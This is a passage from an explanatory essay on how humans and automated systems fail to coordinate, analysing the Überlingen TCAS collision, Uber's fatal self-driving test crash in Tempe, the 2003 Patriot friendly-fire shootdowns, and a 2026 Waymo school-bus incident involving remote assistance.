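- Switzerland wanted the report to list as a cause that the Tupolev had descended through its assigned height of 35,000 feet.
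- Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, asked for more emphasis on the failings of the Swiss company's management and on teamwork in the Tupolev's cockpit.

The Russian argument doesn't fit the timeline well. The Tupolev was still at about 36,000 feet when TCAS first advised a climb, and it took roughly another 20 seconds to reach 35,500. The Swiss point is accurate, but the aircraft collided only 110 feet below the assigned height, and passing 110 feet apart would not have been safe.

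In February 2004, a man whose wife and two children had died in the collision killed the air traffic controller, whom he blamed for their deaths. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of the company's managers, so people other than the controller were still held responsible when the explanation went beyond his actions.

### The earlier warning in Japan

A similar conflict had arisen 17 months before Überlingen. On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, were converging near Yaizu with 677 people on board. A trainee air traffic controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but used the 747's flight number. TCAS then advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain had already begun descending and kept following the controller's order, while the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

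The two aircraft missed each other by roughly 135 metres because the 747's captain saw the other aircraft and swerved beneath it. The violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people. He was flying in daylight, whereas the crews at Überlingen could see only each other's lights at night, and their aircraft were closing at more than 700 knots.

The near miss is evidence that the Tupolev instructor's choice was not just a personal failing, because another experienced captain, at an airline in another country, had already made the same choice. Japan's investigators recommended that ICAO make clear that TCAS takes precedence, but they did not publish their report until 11 days after the Überlingen collision.

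### What changed afterwards

ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003 so that pilots must follow a TCAS resolution advisory even when it conflicts with an air traffic controller's instruction. According to OPSGROUP, an association for flight operations staff, a crew may disregard the advisory if following it would expose the aircraft to a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall. Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* says that pilots who learned to use TCAS in the United States had always put it ahead of air traffic control.

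Engineers also changed the software. The version on both aircraft could already reverse its advice, for instance from "descend" to "climb", if one crew went the wrong way, but only after the aircraft had crossed in height and were then more than 100 feet apart. At Überlingen both aircraft descended at similar rates and stayed within about 100 feet of each other, so TCAS kept advising the Boeing to descend.

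Before the accident, EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, had developed a modification for such cases. Its later simulation indicated that the modified software would have reversed the advice, and that the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had then climbed. An improved reversal function became part of TCAS version 7.1, which European rules required on existing airliners by December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

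### How often do pilots follow TCAS?

The precedence rule works only if crews obey it. The most recent large study, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) for EUROCONTROL, used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. The data date from 2020 or earlier, because *TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data* (Drozdowski, 2020) presented results from the same 12 months.

*What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports that pilots followed only 38 per cent of resolution advisories over nine million flight hours. In 58 per cent of cases, they either did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint notice from the international federations of pilots (IFALPA) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA), puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34 per cent.

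Some of these pilots were only slow to respond. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, though pilots were still not flying almost a third of advisories correctly. But FlightGlobal reports that compliance with plain "climb" and "descend" instructions, the kind given at Überlingen, never exceeded 30 per cent, however long the instructions lasted, and that opposite reactions reached 22 per cent.

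TCAS often gives advisories to aircraft that would have missed each other anyway, for example when one is climbing fast towards a level safely below the other. These figures therefore don't mean that a third of advisories nearly end in a collision. EUROCONTROL also acknowledged that the study was not well suited to measuring the effect on safety directly.

The study did not examine why pilots failed to comply, as *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes. Some may have been obeying an air traffic controller, but others may have been startled, or have seen the other aircraft and judged it harmless. These data therefore don't show how often a person and TCAS still give opposite orders, as they did at Überlingen.

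### Has the conflict gone away?

The conflict has probably become rarer and less dangerous. A pilot who receives both orders today has a clear rule to follow, and the software is more likely to recover if one crew gets it wrong. But an air traffic controller who doesn't know about an advisory can still give an order against it. ICAO's procedures forbid controllers from interfering once a pilot has reported the manoeuvre, but at Überlingen that report came 23 seconds late and nobody on the ground heard it.

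Showing advisories on air traffic controllers' screens would address this more directly. EUROCONTROL has studied the idea, and some control centres have adopted it. At Überlingen, seven seconds passed between the resolution advisories and the second order to descend. If the advisories had appeared on the screen in that time, the controller would probably not have repeated the order that ended the Tupolev crew's discussion. But the screen refreshed every 12 seconds, so they might have appeared too late.

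Such a display would also show only what TCAS had advised, not what the pilots were doing. If crews follow fewer than half of advisories promptly and correctly, an air traffic controller who sees "climb" on the screen can't safely assume the aircraft is climbing.

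## What happens when each leaves the task to the other?

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles per hour as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Neither the software nor the person behind the wheel had braked. Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car.

Uber's engineers had designed the test car's software to leave the hardest emergency braking to the person in the driving seat, but that person, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down at a phone before the car hit a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

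### How Uber divided the driving

On routes Uber had mapped, the software steered, accelerated, braked, changed lanes and obeyed traffic lights. The company's procedures required the operator to watch the road and the software, keep both hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake pedal, and take over in an emergency. Operators also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

Until the autumn of 2017, two people shared these duties, with one ready to take over and the other recording events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, saying that the new tablet had made recording simpler. The change also let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people. Vasquez had begun training as a recorder and switched to the solo role less than five months before the crash.

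Although the second person's main job had not been to act as a lookout, the NTSB considered that having a colleague in the next seat made it more likely that someone would notice a danger, and reminded the driver of her duties. The driver would also have found it awkward to stream a television show with a colleague beside her.

### Why the software didn't brake

The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and used the category to predict where the object would go. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It also used each object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever it changed the object's category. It treated anything in the "other" category as standing still.

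Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, which the engineers had not programmed the software to account for. The software changed her classification several times, never to "pedestrian", and lost the record of her movement each time. It could still have predicted her path if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian and kept that record.

Uber had also restricted emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g (about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road), the software withheld braking for one second. During that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the second began.

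If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked up to the limit. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down. |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg. The software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path. | Looking down |
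| 5.2 | It reclassifies her as "other" and predicts that she will stay where she is. | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will either stay still or travel along the next lane. | Looking down |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane. | Looking down |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her. | Looking down |
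| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and the one-second delay begins. | Looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. The alert sounds as the software starts a gradual slowdown. | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, which disengages the software. |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg. | |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The alert made no difference, because she had already looked up before it sounded.

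About 19 minutes earlier, the car had alerted her that the software was disengaging, and she had taken control three seconds later. With the same reaction time, she would have needed a warning at least four seconds before the impact, but the software identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before it.

### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. They worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's software took over. Uber and Volvo said this was because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car's brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one.

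As at Überlingen, there were two controllers and no clear rule for which had priority. Uber avoided the overlap by removing one of them, but that helped create the gap, because only the driver could then brake hard when the software would not.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even when the driver did nothing, the simulated car missed the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed the sensors worked ideally. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, restaged the crash with a motorised dummy, and the same model of car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly. Herzberg would probably have survived if Uber had left the factory system on.

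The technical obstacles were also solvable. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system takes priority. It also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 in Tempe.

### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB, which does not assign blame or legal liability, gave the probable cause as the "failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors:

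- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of operators
- a lack of adequate ways to address operators' automation complacency, meaning the poor monitoring that tends to develop when a machine seldom goes wrong.

The board traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing. The board did not mention the restricted braking or the disabled factory system in its statement of probable cause, but in its findings it criticised both for increasing the risk of testing on public roads.

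Uber could have discovered that Vasquez wasn't watching the road, because a camera filmed her, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. While the car was moving on public roads that night, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 continuous seconds. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, had never received a reprimand, and had won a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

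Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the crash was predictable. He accused both the driver and the company of complacency, the company because it had dropped the second person when testing seemed to be going well.

### The criminal case

Only the driver faced criminal charges. According to 12News' *Backup driver of self-driving Uber car takes plea deal for fatal crash*, the Yavapai County Attorney's Office cleared Uber in 2019, and Herzberg's family had settled with the company soon after the crash.

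Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) also required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses and left the offence undesignated, so the court could later class it as a felony or a misdemeanour.

NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the prosecutor told the judge Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyers argued that Uber shared the blame because a crash was only a matter of time once the company put her in the car without a second employee.

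The two sides also disagreed about what Vasquez had been looking at, though in every account she was not watching the road. The defence said the television show was playing on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone was at the bottom of the console, where she had been looking, although the phone was out of the camera's view. She had originally told investigators that she was using the tablet, but its data showed that she wasn't.

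Because of the plea, no jury weighed Vasquez's responsibility against Uber's. The outcome looks a lot like Elish's "moral crumple zone", but the fit is imperfect because Vasquez could have put the phone away.

### Individual error or a gap?

Vasquez is easier to blame than the instructor in the Tupolev, because she did not have to choose between two orders and Uber's rules prohibited using a phone. On the piano ramp, nobody had told Ben that the parking brake was his job, but Uber had told Vasquez that emergency braking was hers. She failed to do what her job required, so this was an operator error in the strict sense.

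But her distraction exposed a danger that already existed. Whenever the software recognised a hazard too late for its permitted braking to work, only the operator could brake hard, and the alert would come only after the one-second delay.

*The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams* (Lawless, 2019) calls Uber's car a "poor teammate" because it didn't update its operator when it could have. That criticism is fair for the final 1.2 seconds, but before then the software had not predicted a collision, so it had no definite danger to report. Uber could have programmed an alert for every object the software was unsure about, but the alert might have gone off so often that operators learned to ignore it.

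Vasquez was not the only operator using a phone. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, even though it checked infrequently and usually after a report that someone had broken a rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. These figures don't show how common phone use was, or how many operators would stream a show for a whole trip.

However, Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. None of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents Uber recorded with the software driving involved hitting a pedestrian. People therefore failed far less consistently under this arrangement than they did with the runway change in the flight simulator.

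A third explanation is that the software was poor at detecting pedestrians. Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, which classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. Better detection would have prevented the crash without any change in how the car and driver worked together.

Tempe is therefore a less clear example of a coordination breakdown than Überlingen, but it is still one. Uber put a person in the car because it expected the software to make mistakes, so someone had to decide who would brake when the software made one and how that person would find out in time.

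### Responsible for a brake she didn't control

Tempe also shows a mismatch between authority and responsibility. The software had authority over the brake from moment to moment, but Vasquez, who could override it, was responsible for the outcome, first under Uber's procedures and then in court. To meet that responsibility, she had to monitor the software constantly and judge, mainly by watching the road, whether it was about to make a mistake.

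As Bainbridge argued, people are bad at this kind of job. Neogi and colleagues point out that a much-cited report on human abilities found people to be poor *passive* monitors, not poor monitors in general. An Uber operator's work was close to passive, because on most trips the car drove and the operator waited. Research that the NTSB reviewed also indicates that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Improving the software can therefore make its monitor less reliable long before the software is good enough to do without one. (In Amy Pritchett's drone simulation, by contrast, the monitors were too busy.)

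Adding a human monitor can widen a safety gap, because designers may then leave safeguards out of the machine. Uber's engineers could accept a one-second delay and forgo hard braking because they were counting on an alert driver. After 73 completed loops, the driver had little reason to expect that she would need to intervene. The two safeguards were not independent, so they were more likely to fail together than their separate failure rates would suggest.

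The camera was meant as a check on the operators, but it had the same weakness, because supervisors mostly relied on operators to follow the rules and rarely looked.

### What could an attentive driver have done?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

Herzberg was visible, although she appears in the video from the car's forward-facing camera only about two seconds before the impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much better than the video suggests. Police also stood an officer with a bicycle on the road, and a colleague driving towards her could see her from 637 feet away. The colleague was driving at 5 miles per hour and knew what to look for, so an operator at normal speed would probably have noticed Herzberg from a shorter distance.

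When the software first detected her, the car was still coming out of a curve, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from where it hit her. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight would have stopped in time.

That deadline seems too strict. The board appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that a full stop takes, but a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover in that time at a steady speed. By the board's figures for speed and braking, the car needed about 70 feet to stop, so the driver had roughly 2.6 seconds before she had to brake. She might not have needed to stop, because in most of Volvo's simulated runs slowing the car gave the pedestrian time to get clear.

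However, these calculations are based on an ordinary driver, who would brake on seeing someone in the road. An operator must also judge whether the car is about to brake by itself, and Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. The car had also begun to slow slightly for a planned right turn. A watchful operator who felt this could have thought the software was responding to Herzberg, and waiting one more second to be sure would have used up more than a third of the available time.

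Most attentive operators would probably have braked soon enough to save the pedestrian, so Vasquez's inattention was a cause of the death. But they would have had so little time to spare that an operator could have lost much of it without breaking any rule, for example by glancing down to record an event on the tablet, as the job required.

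## What happens when one partner acts on the other's mistaken judgement?

Either partner can act on the other's mistake. In 2003 the crew of a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British jet that their computer had wrongly classified as an enemy missile. In 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus that was picking up children, after a remote worker wrongly answered a question from the car's software.

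In both cases, one partner made an error and the other acted on it before anyone caught it. Unlike at Überlingen, the partners didn't give opposite orders, and unlike at Tempe, neither waited for the other to act.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (22 March in Britain, the date most accounts use), a Royal Air Force Tornado had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. It seemed to be coming straight at them.

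The crew's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but it received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. The Patriot computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply, and a descending Tornado with a silent transponder met both criteria. The software therefore worked as specified, and the crew followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence.

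The board listed many contributory factors, and most of them concern something that could have exposed the computer's mistake in time.

| Possible safeguard | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|
| The Tornado's encrypted IFF reply | The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely in the power supply. |
| A cockpit warning about the fault | Certain power failures triggered no warning, so the airmen had no reason to use the procedure for a failed IFF. |
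| An unencrypted IFF reply, which all coalition aircraft used | The battery didn't have the codes loaded. |
| Information from battalion headquarters about friendly aircraft | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. |
| Narrower criteria for classifying missiles | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the known threat from Iraq. |
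| Waiting | The computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but the Army trained crews to fire early. |
| A route away from the battery | The planners who wrote the return procedures hadn't allowed for where the Patriot batteries were. |

Some of these safeguards might have failed anyway. For instance, if the power fault disabled the Tornado's whole IFF unit, the aircraft couldn't have sent an unencrypted reply either. The board concluded only that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

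The fault may also have existed for hours. The encrypted IFF passed a ground crew test before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any queries during the mission. The senior officer who reviewed the board's work recommended that after take-off, every aircraft have a control authority query its IFF and confirm a reply. Someone on the ground could then tell the airmen about a fault that their own instruments didn't show.

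### Did the crew or the computer decide to fire?

According to the board, the crew launched the missile, though descriptions of this accident can give the impression that the Patriot fired by itself. The board lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor, but by this it means that the battery was working apart from its battalion.

Still, the crew's decision depended heavily on the computer. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the manufacturer, Raytheon, describing Patriot as having "automated operations" that a person can override. To override a classification sensibly, a person needs a reason to doubt it. This crew had a symbol on a screen, no IFF reply, a poor link to headquarters and a minute to think. The computer had already used the missing reply to classify the aircraft, though the crew may have seen it as separate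 evidence.

The crew and the computer both classified the Tornado as a missile, so their process models matched. The accident fits better as a gap, where the missing action was a check on that classification. Patriot's design relied on the crew to catch false classifications, but their training taught them to trust the system and gave them little practice at recognising false alarms.

The official inquiries didn't treat the crew as culprits. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew had acted within existing procedures and rules of engagement. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) announced the RAF board's findings to Parliament, giving the misidentification as the immediate cause but saying that no single cause was to blame.

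### The second shootdown

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. He was one of two pilots flying back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

A press report in the AI Incident Database says that a Patriot battery mistook a Navy jet for an Iraqi missile and notified an air defence headquarters, which then labelled the jet's path a missile track. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* says that two batteries reported an incoming missile, and that the command centre ordered the battery that seemed to be its target to prepare to launch. The summary of Central Command's investigation didn't explain why the batteries had misidentified the jet.

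More people took part in this decision than in the first one, and communications were better because the batteries could at least reach the command centre. But the batteries passed their mistake on to the command centre. Two matching reports probably looked like confirmation, although two batteries that classify targets by the same rules can easily make the same error. A command centre can correct a battery only if it has information the battery lacks, such as where friendly aircraft are flying.

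The second shootdown is some evidence that the first crew weren't unusually careless, and the near miss in Japan is similar evidence about the Tupolev's instructor. Counting the crews who saw a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile and held their fire would give better evidence.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged the system a substantial success against missiles. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage.

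The board also examined the two shootdowns and a third incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot took for an enemy one. It cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls:

- The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly. It had done so in many training exercises too, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it.
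- Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships didn't share a common picture of the sky. A battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack but not a war in which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and the enemy fired a handful of missiles.

The third shortfall depends partly on the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles. Suppose the computer mislabels one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, a rate invented for illustration. Over 41,000 flights it would produce about four false missiles alongside nine real ones, so roughly three in ten of the missiles on the screen would be friendly aircraft. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles instead, fewer than one in 200 would be. A crew trained to expect 900 missiles would trust the software far too much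 in a war with only nine, even though it was equally accurate in both.

The record from the war was similar to this example. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that 18 per cent of Patriot engagements were friendly fire, which is the share that two friendly aircraft and nine missiles would give.

The Army's first diagnosis focused on the operators. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, then head of the air defence artillery, asked for research because he was worried about a "lack of vigilance" among crews and their "unwarranted trust in automation" (Armed Forces Journal, *Not by widgets alone*). The trust was certainly unwarranted in these two cases, but the Army had taught it to the crews, so it is odd to count it as their failing. Hawley (2017), who led the Army's later work on vigilance, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and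 machine failures.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of a battery, with new software, displays and training. It also wanted a better IFF system, safe corridors for returning aircraft and better links between air defence systems. These measures matter at least as much, because an operator with full control but no new information would probably still have fired at the Tornado.

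### What did the reanalysis add?

Johnson, whose 2017 thesis extended Leveson's methods to cover coordination, tried the accident-analysis version on what the abstract calls "a Patriot missile friendly fire (2003)". The abstract doesn't specify the aircraft, so this could be either shootdown. (A separate MIT thesis by McCarthy, which uses Leveson's original accident model, is about the Tornado.)

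Johnson compared the results with the official accident reports and concluded that the coordination analysis had advantages in identifying what influenced the accident and in generating recommendations. The abstract describes the results as promising.

It's unclear how much the method contributed to this. The person who developed it also judged the comparison, and an analyst who has the official reports can usually find something to add. The official inquiries into the Tornado had also covered a good deal of coordination without using the term. The RAF board identified the missing codes, the weak link to headquarters and the planners' failure to allow for the batteries, and it recommended closer coordination between planning and operations staff.

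So investigators can notice coordination problems after a fatal accident without a special category for them, at least when they investigate as broadly as the RAF did. A method that prompts for such problems might be more useful when an investigator has less time, or before anything has gone wrong.

### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, which under Texas law meant that drivers had to stop and stay stopped. A vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

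An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo's software sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. There was no crash.

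The NTSB defines remote assistance as giving a driverless car information or advice from a distance, so the worker in Michigan was not driving. Waymo classes its system as one that handles all of the driving within set areas and conditions, without needing a person to take over. Formally, the worker only advised and the software decided whether to go, but in practice the worker's answer may have determined that decision.

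### Was it human error?

The NTSB stated as fact that the answer was wrong, but said it was still determining the probable cause. Two days later, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the NTSB had made no such determination. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, and as of early December 2026 the NTSB does not appear to have published a final report.

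The worker's answer was wrong. If the worker had a clear, live view of flashing lights and clicked the wrong button, this was probably a plain operator error. But the preliminary account leaves open several facts that would change how we judge the answer.

It is unclear what the worker could see. The bus was across the road in clear daylight, but the worker could only have seen it through the car's equipment. The picture could have been sharp or blurred, live or several seconds old. Flashing lights are also hard to judge from a still image, because a lamp may be dark when the camera captures it. Investigators would need the images to tell whether other trained workers would have given the same answer.

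The prompt "Is this a school bus with active signals?" also combines two questions, and "No" is the right answer if the vehicle isn't a school bus or if its signals are off. The software couldn't determine from the word alone which of these the worker meant. Someone might also have answered "No" to mean only that they couldn't make out any signals. The NTSB doesn't explain why the prompt called for a yes or no, or say whether the worker could have replied "I can't tell".

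Finally, it isn't known whether the software compared the answer with its own sensor data. The car had stopped for the bus before it sent the question, so something in that data had led it to stop. Waymo's engineers might have programmed it to treat a person's answer as final, or to combine the answer with the sensor data. The software might also have had another reason to move off.

These unknowns leave the incident only partly classified. The outcome clearly depended on the combination of the worker's answer and the car's next action. A third answer option, or a rule that the car stays put when its sensor data conflicts with the worker's answer, might have prevented it. But nobody outside the investigation yet knows whether other competent workers would often have made the same mistake, so it isn't clear that the incident counts as a coordination breakdown.

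### How much should one answer count?

Suppose that Waymo's software combines the evidence properly. It could still pass a loading school bus quite often, as some invented numbers can show.

Suppose a car stops for a bus 1,000 times, and each time its sensors indicate a 90 per cent chance that the bus's signals are on. The signals are on in 900 cases and off in 100. If remote workers give the wrong answer once in 100 times when asked whether the signals are on, they will answer "No" in nine of the 900 cases where the signals are on and in 99 of the 100 where they are off. A car that moves off at every "No" will do so 108 times, and in nine of those cases, or about 8 per cent, children may be crossing in front of it.

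A worker who is right 99 per cent of the time would still be wrong too often for most parents. The true figure could also be lower, because a worker looking at the same poor image that caused the software's error is likely to be wrong too.

Better evidence would help. It would also make sense to require much stronger evidence for a car to move than for it to stay behind a bus, because waiting unnecessarily usually loses a minute or so, while moving too soon may kill a child.

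Staying put can also cause harm. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* mentions a blackout in San Francisco during which hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles. Remote assistance exists partly to get cars out of such situations, and a company would lose some of that benefit if it made its cars ignore remote staff whenever their instructions conflicted with the sensor data.

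### What the companies haven't disclosed

One wrong answer is weak evidence of how reliable remote assistance is, because we don't know how many answers the staff give. Senator Edward Markey, a member of the commerce committee, asked Waymo and other companies, including Tesla and Zoox, how often their remote staff intervene. According to School Bus Fleet, they all refused to say.

His 2026 report, *Remote Backseat Operators*, also found that communication delays between cars and remote staff varied widely, and that each company set its own threshold for a dangerous delay. Waymo was the only company using remote staff overseas, and a substantial share of its remote workers didn't have a US driving licence. That might matter when a remote worker is asked about an American school bus, which has its own signals and rules. It isn't clear that either fact is relevant to the Austin incident, since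 the worker was in Michigan and the NTSB hasn't described the worker's training or licence.

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing that the company's cars contact remote staff when the software cannot determine how to handle a situation. If so, the questions staff answer are harder than average, and a worker could get a fairly high share of them wrong while still doing better than the software would alone. To find out, researchers would need the number of questions, the number of wrong answers and an estimate of what the cars would have done without help. Markey is working on legislation and has urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to investigate further.

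### Most school-bus incidents may have had other causes

The January incident was one of many in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, and remote staff may not have played a part in the others. Waymo gave a different explanation for a group of incidents in autumn 2025, recorded in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour and didn't mention remote assistance in its report. The company finished installing a fix on 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

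*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January schools had recorded 23 of these incidents in Austin and nine in Atlanta, some of them after the fix. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In an email to Waymo, NHTSA asked whether the company had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). CBS News reports that Waymo refused the request.

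Waymo's Peña says that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, and that none of the incidents involved a collision. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman roughly estimates that the cars commit perhaps ten times as many school-bus violations as people do. He points out that most of the reports come from Austin because the buses there carry cameras that record violations. Other cities may therefore have had incidents that nobody counted.

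On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a recall had fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the fix. NHTSA will also investigate the causes of these later incidents, which could include remote assistance or a remnant of the original defect.

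Most of the incidents regulators counted came after the fix, but that doesn't mean the fix made things worse. By Waymo's account, the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and regulators have had much longer to collect incidents since. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the total count isn't public and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The fix clearly didn't end the problem, but we can't tell from these figures how much it helped.

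### Would more human control help?

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended giving people more control over the machine. In Austin, the car consulted a person and then made an illegal manoeuvre that it had avoided until then, possibly because it followed the person's judgement. The two cases give little support to a general rule that either the person or the machine should make the final decision.

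Whether the second partner can add anything seems more important. A Patriot operator who knew where the coalition's aircraft were could have corrected the computer, but the operators who fired at the Tornado had little information beyond the computer's own conclusion. The worker in Michigan could have helped if the picture was good and the question was clear. If the picture was poor, no answer would have been better, provided the car waited by default.

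The two cases differ most in how dangerous it would have been to wait. If the missile was real, it would hit the Patriot crew in about a minute, so holding fire meant risking their lives on the chance that the computer was wrong. The Waymo was empty and had already stopped, and it could have stayed there until the bus driver pulled in the stop arms.

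## What have experiments on human–autonomy teams found?

Researchers can put many crews through the same situation in a simulator to find out how many would do what one crew did in an accident. In some cockpit experiments, most pilots missed important changes in what the automation was doing. In a drone experiment, crews with a software pilot scored about as well overall as inexperienced all-human crews, but they exchanged less information and handled each target less efficiently. These results are only partly about safety, because a crew can do a job badly without endangering anyone.

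### Do pilots notice what the automation is doing?

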